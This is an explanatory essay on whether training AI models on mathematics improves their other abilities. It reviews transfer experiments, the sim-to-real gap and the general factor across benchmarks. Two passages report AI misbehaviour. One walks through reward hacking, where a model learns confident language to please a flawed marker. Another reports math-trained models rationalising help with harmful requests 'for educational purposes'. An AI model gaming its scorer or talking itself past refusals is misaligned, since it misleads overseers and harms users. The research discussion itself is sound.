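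Time is a harder obstacle in medicine. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, argues in the Korea Times article *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that curing cancer requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond. More intelligence might improve the choice of experiments, but it can't make a five-year trial finish in a few days. Patients also forget or omit details, and nobody may try a thousand treatments on one person to see which works best. Some medical tasks are easier to check, though. For example, a model can learn to read scans from old ones whose diagnoses were later confirmed by biopsy.

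In law, a program can check that a cited case exists and that a contract defines its terms, but not whether a judge will find an argument persuasive, and two competent judges may disagree. Developers could invent millions of disputes for a model to practise on, but someone would still have to decide who should win each one.

Robotics shows that being able to check results with certainty isn't enough to train a skill. It's easy to see whether a robot has driven a nail into a plank, but a real robot can't hit ten million nails in an afternoon, and it can't predict exactly how the hammer will slip in its grip.

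Answers can also be easy to check in a field that isn't formal. Weather forecasting, one of Mukunda's examples of a field with fast, clear feedback, has no axioms, but anyone can compare a forecast with the next day's weather, and decades of records provide plenty of practice. Trial and error may therefore also work outside mathematics and coding, in any field where answers can soon be checked against what happens.

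### The gap between simulation and reality

When real attempts are expensive, developers can try to simulate them. In November 2026, Timothy B. Lee, who writes for Understanding AI, used an idea from robotics called the "sim-to-real gap" to explain why AI had transformed programming and mathematics but not most other professions. The gap is the difference between a simulated task and the real one. If it is large, a skill learned in simulation may fail in reality.

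Lee's example of a small gap is walking. The robotics company Figure trained a virtual robot to walk by trial and error, collecting years' worth of simulated practice in a few hours. The trained model then walked in a real robot without any adjustments. Researchers who tried to teach a robot to hammer a nail in this way had much less success. The chief executive of another robotics company explained the difference: "the floor doesn't do anything". A hammer moves in the hand, and a simulation that gets the friction slightly wrong can teach a technique that works only in the simulation.

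Lee thinks there is hardly any gap between practice and the real task in Go, programming and mathematics. Practising a proof in Lean, for example, is the same as proving something in Lean. Office work is harder to practise this way, even though it happens on computers, because almost every profession involves dealing with other people, who are nearly impossible to simulate.

For instance, a model could learn to negotiate by practising against a copy of itself, the way AlphaZero learned Go. It might become excellent at getting a good price from the copy. But a real supplier might take offence at the opening offer and stop answering emails, or agree to a low price and then deliver late.

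Lee explains convincingly why progress is slower in such work, but his argument doesn't rule progress out. He mentions two alternatives in robotics, paying people to produce examples and using an imperfect machine so that it can learn on the job, though both are slow and expensive. His argument also doesn't cover whether a model that has practised only mathematics could become a better negotiator as a side effect. That depends on transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another, and researchers have to measure it.

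### Does the skill belong to Lean or to the method?

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasises that Alpöge and Claude relied for their proof on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that hundreds or even thousands of people wrote over several years. He expects Mathlib to be of little use in biology, business or robotics, where formal checking is hard to get. He also notes that he predicted in 2024 that methods with formal checking would help more in mathematics than elsewhere, and so far he has been right.

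Yudkowsky's prediction, which thezvi quotes, is broader because it covers anything people can definitely test. Bubeck has likewise said that OpenAI's training techniques are general.

Marcus is right about Mathlib, which contains nothing about tax returns or tumours. Lean has wider uses. According to Hindustan Times, Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended. Some researchers are now returning to that purpose, as in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026). But software verification is also a formal domain, so this hardly weakens his argument.

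A better reply to Marcus is that a model can do excellent mathematics without using Lean, even if Lean played a part in its training. Google's Gemini Deep Think worked entirely in natural language when it won olympiad gold in 2025, according to The Indian Express' *When machines do math*. Most of the main results that OpenAI released in October 2026 also had no Lean proofs at first.

The GRPO formula is also not specific to mathematics. It needs several attempts and a number for each, and the number could be a program's running time or a forecast's error. So Yudkowsky seems right that the method extends to whatever people can test, provided that they can test it often and cheaply. His phrase "anything you can definitely test" is broader, because it includes things that take a five-year drug trial to test.

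AI research is the most important case, and much of it fits the four features quite well. A proposed change to how a model learns ends in a measurable result, such as how well the model predicts unseen text, and researchers can try many changes on small models. But a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and a single trial on a large model can be very expensive. It is harder still to reward a model for judging which questions are worth pursuing. Understanding AI says the proof may foreshadow faster AI progress, because improving a model involves similar mathematical optimisation, but adds that nobody knows for sure.

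Marcus and Yudkowsky could both be right, because Marcus doubts that the success will spread to open-ended problems, while Yudkowsky makes a prediction about testable ones.

### Training without a certain check

If no program can check whether an answer is right, developers can mark it with a less reliable method. They might write a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain, and have another AI model award points for each. GRPO can use these scores just as it uses ones and zeros. Suppose four replies to a patient's question earn 6, 4, 4 and 2 points out of 10. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the best reply gets an advantage of +1.41, the middle two get 0 and the worst gets −1.41.

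Now suppose that the marker gives too many points for confident language, so the worst reply, which is full of it, earns 8 points instead of 2. That reply's advantage becomes +1.51, while the best reply's falls to +0.30. The training will mainly teach the model to sound confident. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring. It tends to get worse as training continues, because the model has more opportunities to find the marker's weaknesses.

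In 2025, Guo and colleagues trained their model with an AI marker, a second model that scored its answers, to make it more helpful in general conversation. The marker learned from 66,000 pairs of answers to questions that didn't require much reasoning. An earlier DeepSeek model had judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled so that position wouldn't affect the result. Guo and colleagues also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the marker wouldn't learn to favour long ones.

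They used these scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that using them for more steps might lead to reward hacking. During that stage, the model's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks designed to reflect which answers users prefer. Its score on the mathematics examination rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

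Training without a reliable check can therefore produce large gains quickly, but these gains are less secure than the ones in mathematics. The same stage included rewards for reasoning, so the AI marker may not account for all the gains. The earlier DeepSeek model also judged the pairs using Arena-Hard's own prompt format, so the new model was partly being trained for that test. Guo and colleagues conclude that large-scale pure reinforcement learning remains an open challenge for tasks, such as writing, that nobody can mark reliably.

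Other researchers have tried to do without a marker. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) describes a method that rewards answers to mathematical problems for their format and length instead of checking them against known answers. Another method, which Hubert and colleagues mention, rewards whichever answer most of the model's attempts produce. That can work when the model is usually right, but when most attempts contain the same mistake, the training reinforces it. Researchers can discover this in mathematics by looking up the correct answer afterwards, but they might never discover it in a field without agreed answers.

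Progress on office tasks suggests that models can still improve when their answers can't be checked with certainty. In OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, a model receives a document describing a task from a profession such as social work, real estate or mechanical engineering, and must produce another document in response. Understanding AI reports that the best score rose from 47.6% to more than 85% in about a year. These tasks are much less like mathematics than programming is, so this improvement is better evidence of breadth than another theorem would be. But the score alone doesn't show whether the models improved through practice on similar documents or through skills learned in mathematics and coding.

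## Testing whether mathematical training improves other abilities

To test whether mathematical training improves other abilities, researchers take a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had little further training, and record its scores on tasks outside mathematics. Then they train a copy on mathematics alone and give it the same tests. Unlike any two students, the copy and the original started out identical, so the training must have caused any difference too large to be chance.

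But the mathematics itself may not be the cause of the improvement. A base model often loses marks on questions it could answer, because it rambles or gives the answer in a form that the marking program can't read. Almost any practice at answering questions can fix this. A fair test therefore needs another copy of the model, trained for equally long on something else. Some of the tests should also be very unlike mathematics, because better scores on physics problems full of equations are little evidence that the model has become better at planning a wedding.

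### One model trained in two ways

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on four mathematical benchmarks, four that need other kinds of reasoning, and four that they classed as needing no extended reasoning. They concluded that most models that succeed in mathematics fail to transfer their gains to other fields.

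Their detailed results are less negative. Of the 15 models they list that developers had trained to reason, 14 improved on the other reasoning tasks. The losses were mostly on the non-reasoning tasks, where all nine models trained by imitation (supervised fine-tuning) and one of the six trained by reinforcement learning got worse overall.

The audit can't show that the training method was responsible, because the models also differed in size, starting point and training data. Huan and colleagues therefore trained copies of a single model, Qwen3-14B-Base from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same 47,000 or so mathematical problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, and another imitated long solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, after the researchers had discarded those with wrong answers. The scores are percentages:

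| Group | Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | School competition problems | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 | School competition problems | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Mathematics | MATH500 | Algebra, geometry and other topics | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Mathematics | OlympiadBench | Olympiad problems | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
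| Other reasoning | GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Other reasoning | LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Other reasoning | ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Other reasoning | HeadQA | Exams for healthcare specialists | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Non-reasoning | CoQA | Questions in a conversation about a passage | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Non-reasoning | MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
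| Non-reasoning | IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Non-reasoning | HaluEval | Spotting made-up content | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised all twelve scores, while imitation raised five and lowered seven. The paper reports an average of 60.0 on other reasoning for the reinforcement-learning copy, but the copy's four scores in that category average 51.0. The average before training was 30.2, so the gain is about 21 points, not 30.

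In one example, the imitation copy applied a habit it had picked up that suits hard mathematics to writing an email. Huan and colleagues asked the models for a resignation email and told them to begin by repeating the request word for word. The reinforcement-learning copy did this, but the imitation copy began by thinking aloud about what the user wanted, then repeated itself for some 3,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning had changed the model much less. The reinforcement-learning copy's email departed from the base model's ranking of possible next tokens at 14 points, compared with 158 for the imitation copy.

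### Working out the Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarise such results with a Transferability Index:

relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

index = 100 × (mean relative gain outside mathematics) / (mean relative gain in mathematics)

A positive index means that scores outside mathematics also rose on average. An index of 50% means that they rose half as much as the mathematics scores, relative to where each started.

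Reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2024 score by 42.7 points from the original 13.0, a relative gain of 3.28. The relative gains on the other three mathematical benchmarks were 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, so the mean across all four was 1.76. On the non-reasoning tasks, the gains were 1.82, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.14, with a mean of 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by 1.76 gives an index of 29%. For imitation, the mean gains were 1.57 in mathematics and −0.65 on the non-reasoning tasks, so the index was −41%.

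The index of 29% comes almost entirely from one benchmark, CoQA, where the score nearly tripled from a very low start. That increase accounts for about 88% of the mean gain of 0.52. Without CoQA, the mean gain is 0.08 and the index is about 5%. Removing CoQA changes the result for imitation much less, from −41% to −37%.

CoQA is also a doubtful measure of what a model can do. Huan and colleagues tested Alibaba's finished version of Qwen3-14B, which can answer either directly or after thinking at length. It scored 44.1% on CoQA when it answered directly and 2.6% when it thought first. Turning on thinking is very unlikely to have removed the model's ability to read a passage, so the score must depend heavily on the form of the answer. HaluEval shows a similar drop, from 70.7% to 5.5%. The imitation copy learned from a model that was thinking at length, so the form of its answers may explain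 some of its apparent losses.

Low starting scores distort the index elsewhere too. The highest non-reasoning index in the audit, 104.5%, belongs to a small model whose CoQA score rose from 0.3% to 1.3%, a relative gain of 3.33. For other reasoning tasks, the paper reports indices of 79.6% for reinforcement learning and 68.6% for imitation, but recalculating them from the scores in its table gives 84% and 86%, which puts imitation slightly ahead. Without ACPBench, where the base model scored only 10.7%, the indices fall to 15% for reinforcement learning and about −1% for imitation.

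Dividing by the gain in mathematics can also give a worse index to a model that lost less on other tasks. Huan and colleagues trained a third copy to imitate solutions that the larger model had written without thinking at length. It lost less on the non-reasoning tasks than the other imitation copy, with a mean relative gain of −0.45. But its index was −250%, far worse than the other copy's −41%, because it had improved so little at mathematics.

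Plain differences in points are easier to interpret. On the non-reasoning tasks, the reinforcement-learning copy gained 7.6 points on average and the first imitation copy lost 24.5. Without CoQA, the gain is 4.0 and the loss is 29.9. Reinforcement learning on mathematics therefore made this model much better at some other exam-like tasks and helped little with the rest, but did not make it worse at them.

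### Long solutions and longer training

Imitation does not always harm a model's other abilities. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, compared five ways of training models on mathematics and tested the models on five mathematical and eight general benchmarks. Two models trained to imitate short solutions each got worse on six of the eight general benchmarks. (The paper's text gives seven and eight declines, but its table shows six for each model.) Further training in predicting mathematical text worked better, improving one model on six of the eight and another on four.

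Training on long solutions, in which the writer checks each step and goes back to correct mistakes, had a very different effect. Zhou and colleagues used a harder selection of tests on LIMO, a model trained to imitate long solutions to just 817 mathematical problems. LIMO beat the model it was made from on all six non-mathematical tests. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, its score rose from 26.4% to 44.5%. Its answers also became much longer, going from about 400 tokens to 2,300 on LogiQA, another test of logical reasoning.

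To test whether length mattered, Zhou and colleagues took the mostly mathematical questions used to train another model, s1.1, and had an AI shorten the solutions. Their starting model scored 65.4% on LogiQA before this training. Training on the long solutions raised its score to 73.9%, while training on the short ones lowered it to 59.6%. Since the questions were the same, the gain apparently came from learning to work at length and check, which the short solutions don't demonstrate.

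These results fit those of Huan and colleagues better than they seem to, because Zhou and colleagues tested almost only reasoning. Huan and colleagues also tested LIMO, and found that it had become better at other reasoning tasks and slightly worse at non-reasoning tasks.

Some of the damage from imitation may also come from stopping too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 long mathematical solutions. After one pass, the model had improved at mathematics but gained little elsewhere and got worse at following instructions, much as Huan and colleagues had reported. After eight passes, it had improved almost everywhere. Its score rose from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming, from 44.1% to 63.3% in graduate-level science and from 64.2% to 68.9% in following instructions. Many scores dipped before they recovered,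 so stopping during the dip would have led to the wrong conclusion.

Ren and colleagues also trained the model on long solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 9 by calculating (9 − 5) × 2 × 3. The training raised the science score from 44.1% to 53.0% and the programming score from 37.5% to 43.8%. Countdown contains no science, so the model must have learned a way of working, such as trying something, checking it and starting again. This is the best support so far for Bubeck's hope that the habits needed for proofs will carry over to other fields.

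Mathematical training can also carry unwelcome habits over to other tasks. After training on the long mathematical solutions, the model was much more likely to help with harmful requests. It would begin with a warning, justify helping with phrases such as "for educational purposes", and then comply. Ren and colleagues found this kind of rationalising in 67.3% of its responses to such requests, up from 6.3% before training. They suggest that the model had learned to persist through obstacles, and that it now treated its own tendency to refuse as an obstacle.

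### When the teacher matters more than the subject

In all these imitation experiments, a stronger model wrote the solutions and may have passed on more than mathematics. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, investigated this with a related method, on-policy distillation. A student model attempts a problem, and a teacher model scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it.

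One teacher model, JustRL, was good at mathematics but worse at science than the student. Learning from it lowered the student's science score, whether the practice questions were about mathematics or science. Another teacher, Nemotron, was strong in science, and learning from it raised the student's science score by similar amounts with either kind of question. Problems that a teacher could never solve were as useful for training as those it always solved. Li and colleagues conclude that the student learns the teacher's way of reasoning rather than its answers to particular problems.

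This held when the student and teacher came from the same base model. With an unrelated teacher, the subject of the practice problems mattered more, and programming problems improved programming much more than mathematics problems did.

If a model becomes better at science after imitating mathematical solutions, the improvement may therefore come from imitating whoever wrote them rather than from learning mathematics. Huan and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both used solutions written by Qwen3-32B, which belongs to the same family as the model they trained. Reinforcement learning is a cleaner test of the effect of mathematics itself, because the only feedback is whether the model's own answers were right.

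Even then, the result depends on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the problems from Huan and colleagues' experiment. Both models got better at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. One possible reason is that Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, so it had less to gain from practice at answering questions and more to lose.

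Cheng and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, both before and after training, and classified the strategies used. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Only 12.7% of the answers after training used a strategy absent from the 16 earlier ones, and the base model might have used some of those too if it had made more attempts. Training seems mainly to have made the model favour some of the strategies it already had. This improves its results in fields where those strategies work, but worsens them in fields that need the strategies it now uses less.

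A similar pattern appears within mathematics. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of practice for each target set of problems: problems on the same topic, such as probability, that used a different method, and problems on a different topic that used the same method, such as counting the same collection in two ways. Practice with the same method led to higher scores in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points in the main experiment and 14.3 in a second. For one of the five models, practising the same topic with a different method lowered the average score. If methods matter this much within mathematics, practice in writing proofs should help least in fields that rely on other methods, such as dating a letter from many weak clues.

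### Comparing mathematics with other kinds of practice

Mathematics could improve other abilities without being any better for this than other subjects. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained four copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by reinforcement learning. Each copy practised on 5,000 problems from one subject and then took tests in all four. The table shows the gains in percentage points:

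| Practised on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training in logic raised the mathematics score almost as much as training in mathematics did. Of the four kinds of training, mathematics helped least with science. Yang and colleagues suspect that the text used to train the base model already contained a lot of mathematics, so further training of any kind brought out its mathematical ability.

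The science scores also show why a control matters. The science test, GPQA, offers four possible answers to each question, so guessing would score about 25%. The copy that practised mathematics rose from 10.7% to 19.6%. A model that scores below chance is probably failing to give a readable answer much of the time, so some of the nine-point gain may come from better-presented answers.

The order of training also mattered. When a copy practised science and then mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. When a copy practised mathematics first, its science score was 40.8% after science practice, slightly higher than after science practice alone.

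Transfer from mathematics seems most likely in programming, but the findings conflict even there. *Magistral* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised a 24-billion-parameter model's programming score by 15.6 points. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) also found consistent gains in programming. But *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematical training helps with puzzles and often makes programming worse. *Magistral* also found that training on programming alone raised the score on a mathematics exam by 17.5 points, so even where the two subjects help each other, the benefit does not come only from mathematics.

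### From small open models to Claude

Nearly all these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which are almost certainly much smaller than Claude. They show that practice in mathematics can improve or damage a language model's performance in other subjects, but they can't show how much of Claude's ability outside mathematics came from training in mathematics.

Mathematical training may improve other abilities more in larger models. Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the same mathematical solutions. The 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, the 8- and 4-billion models improved less, and the 1.7-billion model hardly improved or got worse. The smaller models tended to copy the length of the solutions without becoming better at reasoning. If the trend continued up to the largest models, Bubeck's hope would look quite reasonable, but those models are far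 larger than the ones tested.

On the other hand, a small base model can make some easy gains that a finished model has already made. It can learn to state its answer clearly, keep working on a hard question and check what it has written. Claude did all this long before it worked on the Riemann hypothesis, so further mathematics couldn't improve it in the same way.

Companies also train their best models on many subjects, which makes it hard to tell which subject caused a gain or loss. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of mathematics, science and logic, it scored 80.4% in mathematics, 40.0% in science and 95.4% in logic. Copies trained on only one of these subjects had scored 82.8%, 38.3% and 88.1% respectively. A model trained on such a mixture might do well in each subject because it practised that subject, even if nothing it learned in one helped in another.

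An AI company could test this directly by training two copies of a large model, replacing the mathematical practice in one with an equal amount of practice in other subjects, and comparing them on GDPval. The comparison should also include longer tasks, because most of the benchmarks in these experiments consist of short questions with known answers. If the copy without the mathematical practice did much worse at the office tasks, the Riemann proof would become better evidence of general intelligence, since the training that led to it would also have built other abilities.

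### Whether mathematics teaches people to think

The Decoder reports that Bubeck made a comparison with school, where students learn mathematics because it forces them to think logically, not because they will later write proofs. Educators call this idea the theory of formal discipline, and it goes back at least to Plato. Zhou and colleagues likewise open their paper by stating that learning mathematics improves people's general reasoning. But the two papers they cite are reviews, one of arithmetic in the brain and one of the link between spatial and mathematical skills. Neither is about whether mathematics lessons make people reason better about other things.

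In 1901, the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested whether practice at one task improves performance on others. They had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles until they were much better at it, then asked them to estimate the areas of other shapes and sizes. People improved less on these, and the improvement was irregular. The results were much the same when people practised picking out words with certain letters and then looked for different letters. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the tasks share particular elements. They tested only a handful of people, but Goudarzi and colleagues' results with language models point in a similar direction.

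In 1924 Thorndike published a study of more than 8,000 American high school pupils, who took tests of general reasoning a year apart. The subjects they studied in between made little difference to how much they improved. He suggested that some subjects seem to produce good thinkers because good thinkers choose them. For the same reason, an employer who notices that mathematics graduates reason well could wrongly credit their training.

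More recent research provides some evidence that studying mathematics improves reasoning. Matthew Inglis and Nina Attridge, who review the question in their 2017 book *Does Mathematical Study Develop Logical Thinking?*, followed English students through their first year of advanced study in either mathematics or literature. The students judged arguments based on rules such as "if the letter is D, then the number is 3". This rule does not imply that if the number is 3, the letter must be D. The mathematics students became better at rejecting such invalid inferences, and improved more than the literature students, although nobody had taught them this kind of logic. But they did not become better at accepting the valid inference that if the number is not 3, the letter is not D. The students had also chosen their own subjects, so the courses may not explain the difference, and the test was much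 closer to mathematics than most everyday reasoning is.

Chess and music lessons, like mathematics, are supposed to train the mind, and researchers have run more experiments on them. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of chess lessons in a 2016 meta-analysis. Children who took the lessons improved by about a third of a standard deviation more than other children on academic and cognitive tests. However, hardly any of the studies gave the other children a new activity too, so the gain may have come from novelty or extra attention. In 2020, Sala and Gobet combined 54 studies of music lessons, with nearly 7,000 children. The average benefit was small, and close to zero in studies that assigned children at random and gave the comparison group another activity.

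The comparison with school therefore gives Bubeck less support than he might expect. It doesn't count heavily against him either, because adjusting a model's parameters is very different from teaching a child. Experiments on models have found larger effects outside mathematics than most experiments on people. One likely reason is that a child who starts learning algebra can already stop to think and notice a mistake, while a base model may have to learn to do this reliably. A few hundred long solutions were enough to teach LIMO to do it. If learning this explains most of the transfer, training on a million more mathematical problems will improve a model's other abilities much less than training on the first thousand did.

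## Reading correlations between mathematics scores and other scores

Skill in mathematics can be a good sign of general ability even if learning mathematics improves nothing else. The economist Robin Hanson argued this in November 2026 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. A country that trained its students only in mathematics and then gave the best of them its most important jobs might do quite well, because people who are good at learning mathematics tend to be good at learning other hard things. But a country that mainly trained its people in mathematics and sold their advice abroad would not get rich. The world needs few mathematical consultants, and Hanson thinks the training would do too little for productivity in other professions.

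Even if mathematical training had improved nothing else in Claude, the Riemann proof could still be a sign of wide ability, provided that AI models that are good at mathematics are also good at other things. Researchers can check this by comparing the scores of many models on many tests.

### Why a mathematics score predicts other abilities in people

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. At 1, they rise and fall exactly together. At 0, knowing one score doesn't help predict whether the other will be high or low. Below 0, people who do better on one test tend to do worse on the other.

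In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. People with better verbal skills, for example, also tend to have better memories and work faster. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between a wide range of such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

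Suppose scores on a mathematics test and a test of some other ability follow the usual bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. People who score two standard deviations above average in mathematics, roughly the top 2%, will on average score one standard deviation above average on the other test, which is better than about 84% of people. But about one in eight of them will score below average on it.

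Spearman proposed that a single general factor, g, explains all these correlations. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that one dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's test scores. Different sets of tests rank people almost identically on this dimension, with correlations above 0.95. The dimension also predicts how well people do at school and at work.

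### Whether the factor is a summary or a cause

A general factor may be only a summary. A price index is useful and rises when most prices rise, but it doesn't make bread more expensive. Spearman, however, thought of g as a cause, a kind of mental energy that people have in different amounts. Later psychologists have suggested that the cause is the speed or efficiency of the brain.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations could arise without any single cause. If a mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on 50 of them at random, any two tests will share about 25, so their scores will have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5. A general factor will appear in the results, although nothing in the mind corresponds to it. Other psychologists think abilities correlate because developing one helps develop others. For example, reading builds vocabulary, and a larger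 vocabulary makes reading easier.

The two explanations support different predictions about AI. If one cause underlies all of a model's abilities, a model that is superb at mathematics probably has a lot of it and should do well even at untested tasks. On Thomson's account, the model should do well only at tasks that use many of the same small abilities as mathematics. Proving a theorem and calming a frightened patient may use few of the same abilities.

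### How principal component analysis works

Researchers often use principal component analysis to look for a general factor. Suppose they rescale mathematics and science scores to have the same spread, then plot each AI model as a point, with its mathematics score on one axis and its science score on the other. If the scores correlate strongly, the points form a long, narrow cloud. The analysis finds the line along which the points are most spread out, and a model's position on that line is its score on the first component. A second component, at right angles to the first, captures the remaining variation. The same method works with any number of tests.

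Each test contributes one unit of variation, and a component's eigenvalue is the number of units that it captures. When every pair of tests has the same correlation, the first eigenvalue is easy to work out:

first eigenvalue = 1 + (k − 1) × r

- k is the number of tests.
- r is the correlation between any two of them.

If every pair among ten tests correlates at 0.5, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 5.5, so the first component captures 55% of the variation, which is typical of people. If five tests are uncorrelated, the largest eigenvalue is 1, so the first component captures 20%.

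### The general factor in language models

Krakauer collected the scores of 39 language models on 14 benchmarks, covering 2019 to 2025. Most models lacked scores on most of the benchmarks, but 19 had scores on all of a core set of five. The first component of those scores had an eigenvalue of 4.50 out of 5, so it captured 90% of the variation, far more than in people. The five benchmarks test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Since three of them test mathematics or programming, the 90% is weak evidence about tasks unlike exams, such as planning a wedding.

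Larger studies have found a somewhat weaker factor. Ilić and Gignac compared 591 models from a public leaderboard on 12 tests, including law, health and history. The average correlation was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. A test combining statistics, abstract algebra and econometrics had the highest loading (roughly, its correlation with the factor), at 0.96. In early 2024, therefore, a model's score on this kind of mathematics predicted its other scores very well.

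The correlations depended on the mathematics test, though. The same mixture had a correlation of 0.86 with knowledge of health, but two sets of elementary mathematics questions had a correlation of only 0.35 with each other, the lowest in the study. Neither set had more than about 50 questions, so chance had more influence on the scores.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed newer and harder benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination had the fifth-highest loading on this factor, at 0.87, and graduate-level science had the highest, at 0.94.

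The factor looks stronger in models than in people partly because the tests given to models are more alike. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of spatial ability, which psychologists usually include. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, a standard test of reasoning in which the test-taker works out the missing picture in a grid. The models' scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on ordinary benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the models' combined score on this and two other psychological tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the same average. Still, the general factor in models may leave out abilities that the human one includes.

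A general factor also describes differences between models, so it can't show how able any of them are. If every model were equally bad at running a shop, their scores for it would not vary, and the failure would not affect the factor. A group of weak models can have as strong a general factor as a group of very capable ones. None of these studies included a model that had proved a famous conjecture, and a correlation among models that answer between 20% and 90% of exam questions correctly may not hold so far beyond that range.

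### The fall after reasoning models arrived

Krakauer also divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis within each period, using four of the five benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Captured by first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
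| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The first component's share fell from 92% to 64% once companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that AI companies had all been building larger models and training them on more data, which improved all abilities together, and then began to specialise. If so, a good mathematics score is weaker evidence of a recent model's other abilities than it was in 2023.

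But the last period has only four models. Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to test how large a first component could arise by chance. With seven models and four benchmarks, it captured 64% or more of the variance in about one shuffle in twenty, and with four models this would happen more often. The earlier fall from 92% to 80% is better supported, though it compares eight models with seven. The tests may also have become saturated, leaving only small differences between models that are partly due to chance. Correlations would then fall even without specialisation.

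Arithmetic alone would produce almost the same negative correlations that Krakauer takes as further evidence of specialisation. After he removes the first component, most of the remaining correlations between the five benchmarks are negative, with an average of −0.24, which he takes to mean that models gain one skill partly at the expense of another. But the five benchmarks count nearly equally in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average from its scores. Each model's five remainders then add up to zero, and five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25.

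The pairs of scores that stay positively correlated are more informative. Among models that are equally good overall, those that do better at competition mathematics also tend to do better at graduate-level science, and those that do better at school arithmetic tend to do better at programming.

### Removing the effect of release date

Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with spelling, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. The correlation disappears among children of the same age. Release date could have a similar effect on AI models, since developers improve many things each year. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2020 at both mathematics and history, even if the two abilities are unrelated.

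A partial correlation estimates what would remain if release date were the same for every model:

partial correlation = (r − a × b) / √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

- r is the correlation between the two scores.
- a is the correlation between the first score and release date.
- b is the correlation between the second score and release date.

Suppose two scores have a correlation of 0.82, Krakauer's average for eight benchmarks, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with release date, a figure invented for this example. The top of the fraction is 0.82 − 0.81, or 0.01, and the bottom is 0.19, so the partial correlation is about 0.05. This result depends heavily on the invented figure. If each score had a correlation of 0.8 with release date, the partial correlation would be 0.5.

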